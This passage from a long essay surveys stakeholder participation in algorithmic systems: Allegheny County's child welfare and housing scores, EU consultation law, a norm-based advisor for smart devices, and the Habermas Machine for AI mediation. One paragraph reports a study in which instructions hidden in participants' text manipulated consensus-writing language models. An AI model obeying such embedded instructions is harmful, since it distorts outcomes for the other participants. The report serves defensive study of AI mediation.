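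*Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (2021), by Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, examines what people mean by a fair prediction. The researchers built an interface that let parents and social workers examine the data and the algorithm's predictions, and interviewed them while they used it. This allowed people with no training in statistics to express their views on fairness, both as general principles and as reactions to what they saw.

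Designers need affected people's views because they cannot satisfy every definition of fairness at once. Suppose a county receives reports about 1,000 children in each of two groups, and 200 children in the first group and 100 in the second will later be removed from their homes. A tool flags 240 children in the first group and 120 in the second, and half of those flagged in each group are later removed. The tool therefore catches 60% of the removals in each group, but it wrongly flags 120 of the 800 other children in the first group (15%) and 60 of the 900 in the second (about 7%).

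Chouldechova proved in 2017, in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact*, that no imperfect tool can equalise all three of these rates when the groups' underlying rates differ. Someone has to choose which inequality to accept. A parent who has been needlessly investigated might choose differently from a social worker who has failed to protect a child.

Both studies examined the design or reception of a predictive tool. In *Imagining New Futures Beyond Predictive Systems in Child Welfare* (2022), Stapleton, Lee and colleagues also asked whether agencies should have one. They held seven design workshops with 35 people who had been through the child welfare system or worked in it, including parents, lawyers and social workers. Participants discussed existing tools and then imagined other uses of data and technology.

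Workshop participants feared that predictive tools would repeat or worsen the system's existing problems. They proposed using data to support families instead of scoring them, and suggested changes that needed little or no technology. Some thought the money spent on these tools would do more good if agencies gave it to families. The Allegheny tool had cost $1,185,424 to develop and evaluate.

The answers became more radical from one study to the next, but public opinion may not have changed, since participants asked only how to explain a tool better will mostly talk about explanations. The samples were also small, and people with bad experiences of child welfare may be more willing to spend hours discussing it. Answers from 35 people cannot establish how many families in the county oppose the tool, but they do show that a survey asking only about the tool's settings would miss an important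 objection.

### Comic strips about the housing score

The county uses its housing tool because housing is scarce. The flats that become free each year can house fewer than half of the people who need them, leaving a shortfall of more than a thousand places. Staff used to rank applicants with a questionnaire that included questions about such things as selling sex or running drugs. County officials worried that people would not answer truthfully and that the questions could retraumatise them.

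The replacement draws on administrative records. Kuo, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Frontline Workers' and Unhoused Individuals' Perspectives on AI*, give the tool a pseudonym, but the official reports they cite concern the Allegheny Housing Assessment. It predicts how likely three things are if a person stays homeless for the next twelve months:

- more than four visits to an emergency room;
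- at least one stay in a mental health hospital paid for by Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes;
- at least one booking into jail.

The software combines these into a score from 1 to 10, and people with higher scores join waiting lists for more housing programmes, or for more intensive ones. If the county has held data on someone for less than 90 days, or a worker thinks the score is wrong, staff can use a version of the questionnaire instead.

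Kuo and colleagues interviewed 21 people individually: 12 who were or had been homeless, 4 county workers and 5 staff of non-profit services. Some participants might have trouble reading, so the researchers used eight short comic strips instead of a technical report. Each covered one stage of building the system, from defining the problem and choosing the data to testing, deployment and feedback.

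Each strip set up a design choice and then left one panel blank. For example, participants might read that the computer has to estimate who is most at risk, and then be asked what information it should use. The participant suggested an answer and heard some anonymous answers from earlier participants before the researcher revealed the panel that showed what the county had done. The strips followed an invented homeless person, so participants who did not want to talk about themselves could talk about the character. Hearing other people's answers in private also let homeless participants disagree with county workers without facing them.

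The sessions averaged 108 minutes and produced criticisms an engineer could use. Several participants objected to counting hospital visits. One county worker described someone who goes to the emergency room every week, then stops and moves into a tent. The person's health has probably got worse, yet fewer recent visits may lower the predicted risk. Others pointed out that people who distrust hospitals, rely on free clinics or have only just become homeless leave few records, and one worker said that "the lack of engaging in a service is not a lack of need".

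Participants also questioned what the tool was for. A service provider thought it measured costs to powerful institutions more than harm to people, but conceded that there might be no better measures. One formerly homeless participant thought it favoured people who cause problems for others over those who suffer quietly. Some rejected ranking altogether because they regarded housing as a right. They wanted the county to build more housing or to help people before they lost their homes.

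Participants disagreed about whether a system should consider race. One service provider asked how a system could be fair if it ignored race, while a homeless participant who identified as African American thought race should not matter, because "everybody has their battles". Kuo and colleagues report both views without combining them. Interviews are good at revealing considerations the designers missed, but they do not settle how much weight each should have.

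The interviews showed that participants could comment on the algorithm, although a county worker had told the researchers that people would only be able to comment on housing programmes. Nobody built a tool based on the participants' suggestions, so we don't know whether one would rank people better. County workers and service providers put the researchers in touch with homeless people, so anyone who avoided services was unlikely to take part. Participants identified the same weakness in the county's data.

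The old questionnaire was slow and intrusive, but people could read it and argue about it. Service providers remembered discussing it at least once a year and suggesting new questions. The county held some focus groups and information sessions before the new tool arrived, but workers recalled no follow-up. They could not see how the tool weighted different facts, and one said the developers' message was not to ask "what's in the sausage".

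### When people say that the tool should not exist

In its 2024 review, the county discusses the workshops that Stapleton and colleagues held. It lists participants' views that predictive tools widen surveillance and perpetuate racism, that the money should go to families, and that families should have more say over such technologies. The county describes the responses as reflecting concerns about the tool "that did not appear justified".

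The Allegheny County Department of Human Services has a reasonable complaint on race, because the participants did not see the evidence that algorithms had reduced racial gaps, and some were talking about child welfare in general. But evidence about racial gaps cannot show that a family is wrong to dislike surveillance or to prefer cash to software. Better information would not correct the wish for more involvement either, because that wish is not a factual mistake.

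Pandey and Saxena call the underlying problem the "legibility trap". Agencies keep records in categories set in advance, such as the number of meetings or comments on data security. In their view, a demand to abandon the system fits none of these categories, so it disappears from the official account. The county's review suggests a slightly different problem, since officials recorded the objection but treated it as a misperception to correct, so it had no more effect than if they had left it out.

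Since 2016 the county has removed the tool's prediction of new reports and introduced the low-risk protocol. It credits frontline staff, evaluators and its own data analysis with shaping such revisions, but doesn't credit any change to the families or the workshops. Its plans at the end of the review concern how staff work with the algorithm. In October 2026 its website still described the tool as in use. Kuo and colleagues likewise report no change to the housing tool, although some service providers contacted the county afterwards to ask for improvements.

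Agencies sometimes abandon these systems. *The Number That Knocks* (PMC Intelligence Desk, 2026) reports that Oregon ended a similar child welfare tool in 2022, weeks after an Associated Press investigation into racial disparities. The source is an advocacy newsletter hostile to such tools, and the timing alone does not prove that the investigation caused the decision. The newsletter also describes a new federal programme offering up to ten grants of $400,000 to $600,000 to child welfare agencies for predictive analytics, so families elsewhere may soon be scored by similar tools.

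Pandey and Saxena care about whether anyone outside the agency can stop the system. They compare Allegheny with two police cases. One is Detroit, where the police acquired facial recognition in 2017 without a public hearing or a council vote. Residents campaigned against it, and in 2020 the activist Tawana Petty told the council that the city was using a racially biased technology on Black residents. The council extended the contract. A later ordinance requires hearings and a vote on new surveillance technology, but it exempts emergencies, and the police define what counts as one.

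In Oakland, by contrast, the police need the city council's approval before they acquire surveillance technology. The council must first consider the recommendation of an independent privacy commission and find that the benefits outweigh the costs. The police must also report every year. Residents won these rules through years of organising. Pandey and Saxena compare this with the typographers in UTOPIA, whose union had power that did not depend on their employer's goodwill.

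Even there, the commission has nine volunteers and no full-time staff, and a lawsuit accused the city of withholding documents from it. Pandey and Saxena give no example of the council using its power to reject a technology. They make a good case that an agency can ignore people who have no power to stop it, but three cases chosen for their differences cannot show how often a veto changes the outcome.

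Giving parents a veto would raise a further problem in child welfare, because the people with the strongest reason to refuse scrutiny include some who are hurting their children. Parents' objections still deserve attention, since most have nothing to do with hiding abuse. But this problem is a reason to give the veto to a body that hears from both parents and people whose abuse as children went unnoticed.

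### Unpaid work and the appearance of consent

Some critics think consulting people without giving them power can be worse than not consulting them at all. Mona Sloane and colleagues, in *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2022), distinguish participation as work, as consultation and as justice. People participate as workers when they label images or otherwise improve a system, often without pay or even knowing it. Consultation can give an agency advice and a claim to public support while the people consulted get nothing. Participation as justice requires lasting relationships in which the community shares power.

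Abeba Birhane and colleagues argue in *Power to the People?* (2022) that participation can benefit marginalised communities but that organisations can also co-opt it, so one should ask who mainly benefits. They count abstaining as a possible form of participation, and cite research on older people who declined to take part in evaluating a technology. Researchers who report only the views of those who turned up leave out these refusals. They could also record how many people declined and, if those people were willing to say, why.

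After years of campaigning in Detroit, Petty said she was "beyond exhausted". Pandey and Saxena argue that repeatedly asking people to describe harm and then not responding injures them, separately from any harm the system does. Their evidence for a lasting psychological effect is thin, since it rests mainly on statements like Petty's. Even without that evidence, an official who already knows that nothing will change should not ask people for their limited time.

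Designers can answer part of this charge by paying participants. Kuo and colleagues paid each one $60, or about $33 an hour. One participant also learned from the comics which records affected her score and planned to send the county new medical documents. A county worker decided to explain scores more openly. These are real benefits, though they help people cope with the tool without changing it.

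Agencies could also consult people earlier, before spending money or signing a contract. Kawakami, Coston and colleagues designed *The Situate AI Guidebook* (2024) for this purpose, working with staff from four American public agencies and members of three community advocacy groups. It contains questions for agency leaders, developers, frontline workers and others to discuss when someone proposes an AI system. The questions cover the system's goals and intended use, its social and legal implications, the limits of the data and how the agency would govern it. The agency can still decide not to build the system at that stage, which costs much less than abandoning it after launch.

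But the agency decides whether to use the guidebook and whom to invite. Pandey and Saxena quote a public-sector director who said that sharing power "feels a little foreign".

Saxena, Chambers and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging Practices in Participatory AI Design in Public Sector Innovation*, suggest ways to make the results of consultation easier to check. They cite Boston, which documented how public comments had changed project plans, and they want cities to write consultation into their contracts with software companies. They also acknowledge there is little evidence that participatory design leads to more responsible AI. A public log of changes would at least show when a consultation had changed nothing. It could also encourage agencies to make many small changes while leaving the main objection unaddressed, so it should include the requests an agency refused and its reasons.

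### Who speaks for the child

The screening tool exists to protect children, but the county's list of its meetings includes none with children or young people. Many of the children are too young to be asked, and different adults may claim to speak for the same child. For example, if a neighbour reports that a three-year-old is often left alone, his mother may say that he needs her and that an investigation would frighten him, while the caseworker says that he needs protection. If the case goes to court, a judge decides what is best for him.

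Parents and caseworkers have different reasons to fear mistakes. A needless investigation falls mainly on the family, whereas a caseworker may be blamed if she dismisses a report and the child is later injured. Even if everyone is sincere, a workshop of parents will therefore tend to stress needless investigations, and a workshop of caseworkers will tend to stress wrongly dismissed reports. Hearing from both groups is better than hearing from one, but it does not reveal what the child, who can suffer from either mistake, would say.

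Pennsylvania law tries to distinguish the child's welfare from the child's wishes. The court appoints a lawyer as guardian ad litem, who represents the child's best interests but must also tell the judge what the child wants, as far as that can be determined. Similarly, Article 12 of the United Nations Convention on the Rights of the Child gives children who can form their own views the right to express them in matters that affect them, and requires adults to give those views weight according to the child's age and maturity. The United States has signed the convention but not ratified it.

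These rules mostly concern decisions about one child, and nothing comparable ensures that children have a say in an algorithm that will affect thousands of them. Mihalcea and colleagues want foster children to have a say, and add that developers should start with the problem instead of assuming that AI is the solution.

Suitable methods exist for involving children in design. Kuo and colleagues based their comic strips on a technique that researchers developed in 2007 for designing with children, and another team has since tried it with preschoolers. Kuo and colleagues suggest adapting their version for children whom an agency has placed outside their homes. In 2002, Allison Druin described four roles for children in designing technology. They can use a product while adults watch, test a prototype, give information at chosen stages, or work as partners throughout.

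A twelve-year-old may have no opinion on how a tool should weigh jail records, but she can say what happened when an investigator came to her school, whom she would trust with a secret, and which facts about her family she would hate a stranger to read. Some of these answers are directly relevant to which data the tool should use. Children in care may also worry that their answers will affect where they live, so the interviewer should not be someone who makes that decision.

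Preparation also helps. The Annie E. Casey Foundation's *New Tool Kit Helps Youth in Foster Care Prepare for Family Court* (2026) introduces material for involving young people in their own hearings. A similar kit could explain a risk score. Adults who grew up in care are another source of preferences, because they can describe what they would have wanted and no longer depend on the agency. But they are also proxies, and they remember the system as it was ten or twenty years ago.

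### What European law requires

Nothing in the county's account of its meetings suggests that the law required it to consult the families it would score. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has imposed a limited duty of this kind since May 2018. An organisation must assess the impact on data protection before it processes personal data in a way likely to put people's rights at high risk. Under Article 35(9), it must also seek the views of the people concerned or their representatives "where appropriate", without compromising commercial or public interests or security.

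The organisation is the first to judge what is appropriate. In 2017, European data protection authorities advised it to record its reasons if it decides not to ask people for their views, or if it goes against the answers. This would be useful in a case like Allegheny's, because officials would have to explain in writing why they had left families out. But the article does not oblige anyone to follow the views they receive.

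Article 27 of the EU's AI Act also requires some organisations to assess the impact on fundamental rights before they first use most kinds of high-risk system. It applies mainly to public bodies and to private organisations that provide public services. They have to describe how they will use the system, which groups it is likely to affect, what harm it could do them, how people will oversee it, and what will happen if something goes wrong, including how to complain.

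The article does not require consultation. Recital 96, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, says only that organisations "could involve" representatives of affected groups, independent experts and civil society organisations where appropriate. In 2023, the European Parliament proposed requiring organisations to involve such representatives as far as possible, but the final text left this out.

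Article 27 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Article 27 covers the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and the new date for these is 2 December 2027. The list includes systems that help public authorities decide who is eligible for essential benefits and services, so a European version of the housing tool would probably count. It does not name child protection, so a hotline score might fall outside it.

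Both laws allow representatives to speak for the people affected. de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026), in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, took a similar approach in a Dutch city that uses software to help caseworkers decide who qualifies for welfare. They worked with eight people from the municipality, civil society organisations and the offices of municipal ombudsmen, who investigate residents' complaints. The participants mapped how the system worked and found dangers that the city's public register of algorithms did not reveal, such as people being unable to contest a wrongful decision.

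Unlike a parent at a public meeting, a Dutch municipal ombudsman reports to the city council, and the municipality has to cooperate with the ombudsman's investigations. Ombudsmen also see many complaints and can recognise patterns. However, they know most about the people who complain, and someone who never learns that software affected a decision has little reason to contact them.

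## Mediation between stakeholders who disagree

When people in Allegheny County disagreed about whether a housing score should consider race, the researchers recorded both views without trying to reconcile them. A vote could settle such a question by counting the positions people already hold. In mediation, a third party, human or machine, helps people who disagree reach a position they can accept, even if none of them held it at the start.

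Suppose the volunteers at the food charity in Pittsburgh want a limit of twenty minutes' driving, while a pantry half an hour away wants no limit. A vote between the two leaves one side with nothing. Asking the volunteers why they want the limit might reveal that they dislike driving in the evening but do not much mind the distance. A morning delivery, which was not an option in the vote, would then suit everyone.

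### What a human mediator does

A mediator, unlike an arbitrator, usually cannot impose an outcome. She listens to the parties, asks the reasons for their demands, and suggests terms that any of them can refuse. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker et al., 2024) describes a "caucus mediator", who meets each party privately before proposing terms she hopes all of them will accept. People may tell her in private what they would hide from an opponent, such as the least they would settle for.

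Mediators sometimes work from a single draft. *Getting to Yes* (Fisher and Ury, 1981) describes how American mediators did this at Camp David in 1978, in the peace talks between Egypt and Israel. The Americans listened to both sides, wrote a text to which neither was committed, asked both to criticise it, and revised it through about 23 drafts in thirteen days. Neither side had to make a concession before seeing the whole deal.

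Human mediation suits disputes with few parties and plenty of time. Some decisions must be made within seconds, such as whether a household device should report something it has recorded, and for these researchers have tried software that reasons from stakeholders' rules. When a decision affects ten thousand residents, a mediator cannot talk privately with each of them, so researchers have also tried software that drafts statements for a group.

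### The Jiminy advisor

Liao and colleagues' Jiminy advisor guides a device in morally sensitive situations when there is no time to ask the stakeholders. A knowledge engineer asks them in advance which situations they consider sensitive and what the device should do, perhaps by having them fill in a table. The advisor stores each stakeholder's answers as norms, which are if-then rules. Some norms create obligations. Others state that one thing counts as another, such as a signature counting as agreement to a contract. Permissive norms make exceptions, such as allowing a professional to break confidentiality when a client is a danger to others.

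An argument starts from facts and applies one or more norms to reach a conclusion. It attacks another argument if its conclusion conflicts with the other's conclusion or with one of the other's intermediate steps. Permissions outrank obligations, so an obligation cannot defeat a permission.

The software looks for sets of arguments that a person could accept together, called extensions. No argument in an extension may attack another, and if an outside argument attacks one of them, some argument in the extension must attack it back. If the largest extensions support conflicting actions, the device faces a dilemma.

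The running example is a smart speaker that collects data about its users. It has picked up signs of a danger that could cost many lives. Its manufacturer is registered in Norway. The three stakeholders have these norms:

- **The law:** the manufacturer's device should obey the law, and a company doing business in Norway must comply with the GDPR.
- **The user:** a device that collects data should protect its users' privacy, and a device that learns of a grave danger to society should report it.
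- **The manufacturer:** a device that detects such a danger should collect data without users' permission, and a company registered in Norway counts as doing business there.

Liao and colleagues also stipulate which conclusions conflict. Protecting privacy conflicts with obeying the law, collecting data without permission, and reporting the danger. Collecting data without permission also conflicts with obeying the law and with the GDPR. Two of these attacks go only one way. The conclusion to protect privacy attacks the conclusion to report the danger, and the conclusion to collect data without permission attacks the conclusion to obey the law.

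The advisor tries four ways of combining the stakeholders' views, in this order:

| What the advisor considers | What it finds |
|---|---|
| Each stakeholder separately | The law: obey the law. The user: protect privacy. The manufacturer: collect data without permission. |
| All their arguments together | Either collect data without permission and report the danger, or protect privacy |
| Arguments that combine different stakeholders' norms | Either obey the law, comply with the GDPR and report; or collect data without permission and report; or comply with the GDPR and protect privacy |
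| The same arguments, with priorities among stakeholders | Obey the law, comply with the GDPR and report |

When the advisor considers the stakeholders separately, each recommendation conflicts with the other two. Combining all the arguments eliminates the one for obeying the law. The data-collection argument attacks it, and the only argument that could counter that attack is the privacy argument, which itself conflicts with obeying the law. The data-collection argument also defends the user's argument for reporting, because it attacks the privacy argument, the only one against reporting.

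The manufacturer's norm establishes that the company does business in Norway, and the law's norm requires such a company to comply with the GDPR. Together, the two norms create a new argument that the company must comply, which neither stakeholder's norms support alone. This argument attacks data collection and so protects the argument for obeying the law. The advisor now has three options instead of two.

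Combining norms can also resolve a dilemma. In a variation on the example, Liao and colleagues replace the GDPR norm with one that permits companies doing business in Norway not to protect users' privacy. As they set up the conflicts, this permission defeats the arguments for privacy and for data collection. The only remaining option is to obey the law and report the danger.

In the original example, the advisor has to use its priority rules. One puts the law above the manufacturer when a device collects data, and another puts the law above the user when the device has found a danger. Under these rules, the arguments for obeying the law and complying with the GDPR defeat those for privacy and data collection. Reporting was the user's idea, and the user ranks below the law, but it is still accepted because the argument against it has been defeated. The speaker can explain its decision to the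 user by going through these steps.

If the priorities fail too, the advisor falls back on a default. In an extended abstract of the work, Liao and colleagues explain that designers can set these defaults beforehand because the advisor operates only in situations they have already identified. Their reason for not settling everything beforehand is that a device's stakeholders change during its lifetime. With the advisor, designers can add or remove a stakeholder and still see who supported each decision.

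Speed is also a problem, because the number of possible sets of arguments grows exponentially from one way of combining them to the next. Liao and colleagues suggest that a self-driving car could act on the best recommendation available at a deadline. In sensitive cases, stakeholders might prefer the advisor to stop as soon as it finds no dilemma, so that it ranks the stakeholders only if necessary.

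Combining the norms resembles mediation, because a good mediator also notices when two parties each have part of an answer. Ranking the stakeholders is arbitration, since the user never agreed to give up her privacy and had no chance to refuse.

### Who ranks the stakeholders

The priority rules can determine the outcome. If the rule about dangers ranked the user above the law, the same reasoning would lead the speaker to protect her privacy, comply with the GDPR and keep quiet about a threat to many lives. Liao and colleagues assume that someone has supplied the rules, and say only that the rules come from a "domain specific" source.

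*Building Jiminy Cricket* (Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre, 2019), an earlier version, has the same gap. A smart home detects marijuana smoke in a teenager's room. Under the parents' norms, it should tell them and not the police, but under the law's norms, it should alert the police. The manufacturer wants to protect its customers' privacy unless the law requires otherwise. The software chooses by ranking the values behind the arguments, with legality first and family autonomy fourth. Under the method that gives a clear answer, the option backed by the highest-ranked value wins however many other values oppose it, so the house alerts the police. If family autonomy ranked first, the house would tell only the parents. The teenager's view appears as one entry among the family's norms, a claim that medical use is not illegal, and a sensor reading defeats that claim.

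The stakeholders could choose the priorities themselves, but they would probably disagree about those for the same reasons. Baum identified the same problem with voting on who gets to vote. It may be less serious here, because people sometimes agree on who should decide a certain kind of case even when they disagree about the decision. Liao and colleagues compare this to international law, in which no country outranks another but each country's legal code has rules for disputes that cross borders. But courts developed those rules over a long time and can revise them, whereas a manufacturer with a deadline for shipping a speaker would probably write the priorities itself.

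Liao and colleagues prove that their method has certain logical properties but do not test it with real stakeholders. They say it is still difficult to evaluate the shortcomings of any such approach, apart from the engineering challenges.

### A house that would not evacuate

In *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, Dennis and Fisher (2024) argue that a device can follow rules that stakeholders have read and approved and still behave incorrectly. Their example comes from software they had helped to develop.

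The software controlled a smart home according to the principle of double effect, which comes from Catholic theology. The principle allows an action with both good and bad effects if it is meant to do good, no bad effect is intended, the good outweighs the bad, and the bad effect is not the means of achieving the good. In the example of a fire at night, having the lights on scores −1 because it uses resources, and people being safe scores 10. The developers expected the house to turn on the lights and tell everyone to leave.

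The programmed reasoning ruled out having the lights on. People needed the lights to see their way out, so a bad effect, having the lights on, was the means to a good one. The principle forbids that even when the net benefit is 10 − 1 = 9. Each line of the model looked like common sense, and Dennis and Fisher think many people would have missed the problem. The developers could not agree on how to fix it. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating the use of resources as a further consequence of the lights being on, so that the bad effect is no longer a means of leaving the house.

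The Jiminy example has a similar problem. A user might approve of both her norms, one for privacy and one for reporting dangers, but on their own these norms lead the speaker to protect her privacy and never report the danger.

Dennis and Fisher propose two kinds of check, one of which is whether the software applies its ethical theory correctly. They describe a robot that followed Isaac Asimov's fictional laws, which put human safety first, then obedience, then the robot's own survival. Its developers went through every combination of preferences among two or three possible tasks and confirmed that the robot put itself at risk only when every alternative broke a higher law. This did not test whether anyone wanted a robot to follow those laws.

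The other check uses scenarios in which the right answer is clear. A smart home should evacuate its occupants in a fire, day or night, and a pilotless aircraft in an emergency should not land on a public road if there is an empty field. A device that learns its users' values over time could repeat these tests and raise a warning if those values led to strange behaviour.

Designers still need stakeholders to say what should happen in each scenario. The tests help least when stakeholders disagree about the right answer. A smart speaker could pass every test about fires and still make a choice about privacy that half its stakeholders would reject.

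### The Habermas Machine

Stakeholders can give their views to the Habermas Machine in ordinary prose, rather than as the rules that the Jiminy advisor requires. Researchers at Google DeepMind and several universities built it from language models. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would come to agree. Tessler and colleagues tested the machine on questions of British public policy, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16 or privatise the National Health Service, but not on how an automated system should behave.

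The experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. They usually worked in groups of five and considered three questions in about an hour. For each question, participants privately wrote a short opinion, averaging 65 words. The machine used these opinions to draft several group statements, which the participants ranked. Each participant then wrote a criticism of the winning statement, and the machine drafted revised versions for them to rank. Finally, they chose between the original winner and the winning revision. Participants knew that an algorithm had written the statements, and they never spoke to one another.

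One of the machine's two language models writes many candidate statements. The other uses each participant's opinion to predict how that person would rank them. The software combines the predicted rankings in a simulated election and shows the group the winners. Unlike the Borda rule from the Pittsburgh project, its voting method is designed so that adding near-copies of a statement does not change the result. Participants also vote, but on drafts written to accommodate them, and they can ask for changes.

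To compare the machine with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and picked one person in each at random to mediate. They trained these mediators and promised them a generous bonus for each statement their group preferred. Groups preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%. The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words to the humans' 105, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers controlled for length. A separate panel of 155 people found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but no better at summarising the opinions fairly or including the minority's view.

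The machine did modestly better than amateur mediators. Professional mediators might have done better, and the task left out much of their work, such as questioning the parties and revising a draft after hearing objections. The machine's more practical advantage is speed, since it took seconds and the human mediators took several minutes.

Criticism improved the statements. In the three main experiments, with 1,692 participants, people preferred the revised statement 64% to 68% of the time. They might have preferred it only because they had put more effort into it, so the researchers ran another experiment in which the machine wrote some of the new statements without using the criticisms. Groups ranked the statements that used the criticisms higher.

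### Who changed their minds

Participants rated how far they agreed with a position on each question before and after the discussions. Tessler and colleagues measured a group's agreement as the gap between the percentages on each side. A group of five scores 20 if it splits three to two and 60 if it splits four to one, so one person joining the majority adds 40 points. Agreement rose by about 8 points on average, which is equivalent to about one such change in every five discussions. In one experiment, the share of groups in which everyone took the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

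Another 372 people rated one another's opinions instead of group statements, and their agreement did not change, so learning what others thought was not enough to bring people closer together. But groups seemed to converge even when they preferred the human mediator's statement, which suggests that the benefit comes from mediation in general and does not require a machine.

The researchers also measured how much the statements reflected minority views. They used software to place each text on a scale between the two sides, then calculated what mix of majority and minority opinions would match the position of the group's statement. On average, the minority made up 29% of a group. Its opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones, so criticism gave the minority more influence than its size alone would have. The scale is a rough guide, since people's places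 on it explained only 41% of the variation in how they rated their own positions.

Even so, participants' opinions moved towards the majority view overall. The majority grew in 29% to 32% of discussions and the minority in 20% to 26%. A minority can therefore gain influence over the text while losing supporters in the group. This could be fair if the majority had the better arguments.

Most participants had come from a website for paid online research, so Tessler and colleagues repeated the exercise with 200 people representative of the British population. The new participants met online for an hour a week over three weeks and discussed nine questions. Agreement rose again. Support for trying to reduce the number of people in prison went from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country went from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit did not change. The researchers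 called this a virtual citizens' assembly, but it lacked the expert witnesses and fact-finding stage that real assemblies normally have.

### Using it to decide how a system should behave

The procedure does not depend on the topic. A county could ask parents, caseworkers and adults who grew up in care to write down what a child welfare screening tool should do, and have software draft statements for them to criticise. Each person would contribute in private, so a parent would not have to contradict a caseworker in person. Kuo and colleagues interviewed people individually about the housing tool for a similar reason.

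Stakeholders can agree on a statement that is too vague to design a system from. Almost everyone could support a tool that "protects children without intruding on families unnecessarily", but an engineer could not use that to decide which scores should trigger an investigation. A mediator for automated systems would have to propose specific settings and show what each would do, as the website for exploring kidney policies does for committee members. The group would also need to test the settings on particular cases, for the reasons Dennis and Fisher give.

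Participants would also need reliable information. The Habermas Machine does not check facts, and Tessler and colleagues warn that ill-informed opinions can produce an ill-informed statement. A later essay, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation*, suggests that a language model could help people learn about a topic and put their views into words before the group begins deliberating. It also warns that one-to-one coaching increases the risk of manipulation.

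The people in these experiments also faced no consequences if a statement went against their views, whereas a parent who agrees to a screening rule may have to live with its effects.

### Agreement that hides a conflict

A statement may win support because it is vague, or because people are tired of arguing. Tessler and colleagues accept that someone can endorse a statement as the outcome of a fair process without fully agreeing with it, which they call "settled disagreement". After 60% of discussions, participants reported that their view had not changed. Yet after 67%, they said the group's final statement expressed their current view better than the opinion they had written. The machine may have put their view into better words, or the statement may have been broad enough to cover several views.

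The outside panel rated the machine's statements more informative than the human ones, so they were probably not empty. But these experiments didn't test the machine on groups larger than five. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation* warns that trying to please a large group could produce short, bland statements, and that people would struggle to check whether a statement based on 1,000 opinions was accurate.

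The essay's main suggestion is to work in stages. A thousand residents would form 100 tables of ten, and each table would agree on a statement. The software would then look for common ground among the statements from ten tables at a time, and finally among the ten statements that result. People could inspect the statements at every stage. However, if 100 residents share an objection and one of them sits at each table, every table might leave it out, and an objection held by a tenth of the residents would disappear in the first round.

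*Generative Social Choice* (Fish et al., 2023) uses a language model to produce several statements rather than a single one, chosen so that any large enough group with similar views has one that represents it. These statements would show a council where its residents disagree, but the council would still have to decide what to do.

### Steering by the mediator or the participants

A human mediator can favour one side by choosing what to put in the draft. Software can do the same for many groups at once. There is good evidence that slanted writing software can influence people. In a 2023 experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, 1,506 people wrote about whether social media is good for society, some of them with an assistant set up to argue for one side. The assistant affected what its users wrote and the opinions they reported afterwards.

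Tessler and colleagues looked for this kind of effect and found that groups that saw more statements leaning towards one side were not significantly more likely to move that way. This is some evidence against accidental bias in their model, but it does not show that a mediator designed to steer people would fail. The analysis also measured only which side a statement favoured, so it could have missed other kinds of influence, such as leaving out an inconvenient option.

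Steering could also happen before anyone sees a draft. The machine shows people only the statements that win its simulated election, and *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation* reports that this step did the most to make the statements popular. The election relies on predictions of how each participant would rank the drafts. These may be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English or do not express themselves clearly, so they might never see the draft they would have liked best. The essay recommends showing participants their predicted rankings so that they can correct them. This seems essential for any public use, since otherwise nobody outside the project would know whose preferences the machine had predicted wrongly.

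Participants can also try to steer the machine. In a 2025 study of consensus-writing software, Gudiño-Rosero and colleagues hid instructions to the language model inside participants' contributions. These instructions could change the resulting statement, especially when the consensus was ambiguous to begin with. Extra training made the models more resistant but did not solve the problem. The study used small models and not the Habermas Machine itself, but the risk applies to any automated mediator that reads what people write.

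### Unequal parties

Critics of human mediation have long worried that weaker parties concede too much. The legal scholar Owen Fiss argued in *Against Settlement* (1984) that a poorer party to a lawsuit may settle for too little because it cannot afford to gather evidence, wait for the money or pay for a trial. Trina Grillo argued in 1991 that compulsory mediation in family courts could harm women, partly by pressing them to compromise and to hold back justified anger.

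The Habermas Machine removes some of this pressure because participants cannot interrupt or intimidate one another, and each person's predicted ranking counts equally. According to *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation*, participants almost never reported feeling unwanted pressure to adopt a view. But the experiments grouped strangers at random and gave none of them power over the others, so the results cannot show what would happen between a parent and the agency that may investigate her.

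In *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, Blair and Larson (2025) describe software that searches for the wording that serves the worst-served participant as well as possible. In computer experiments, it served that participant better than the Habermas Machine's method did. This would help people with unusual views, but not those who are afraid to write down what they think.

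Keeping people apart during mediation gives them little chance to build trust, which matters because a county and its families will have to deal with each other long after they agree on a statement. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, accepts that the Habermas Machine's results are statistically sound but argues that AI should support the human relationships in democratic deliberation. One compromise is for a human mediator to bring the machine's drafts to a meeting and edit them as people respond.

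Even an ideal mediator cannot change what happens if the talks fail. Fisher and Ury advise negotiators to compare any offer with the best they could do without an agreement. In Allegheny County, parents who reject every draft would still live with the current tool, while the county would lose little. Parents might endorse a statement that is only slightly better than no agreement, and their rating would look like real agreement. Asking them separately whether they think the rule is right and whether they accept it only because the alternative is worse would at least reveal the difference.

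## Rules for language models written with public input

Mediation requires knowing who the parties are, but the developer of a general-purpose language model cannot list all the groups with a stake in it. Allegheny County could have made such a list for its screening tool, even if it didn't invite every group. In the same minute, a language model may help a tenant in Leeds write to her landlord, summarise job applications for a firm in Lagos and explain a diagnosis to a patient's daughter. The landlord, the applicants and the patient are indirect stakeholders, and many of them will never learn that someone used the model. People also find new uses after a model's release, so any list would soon be out of date.

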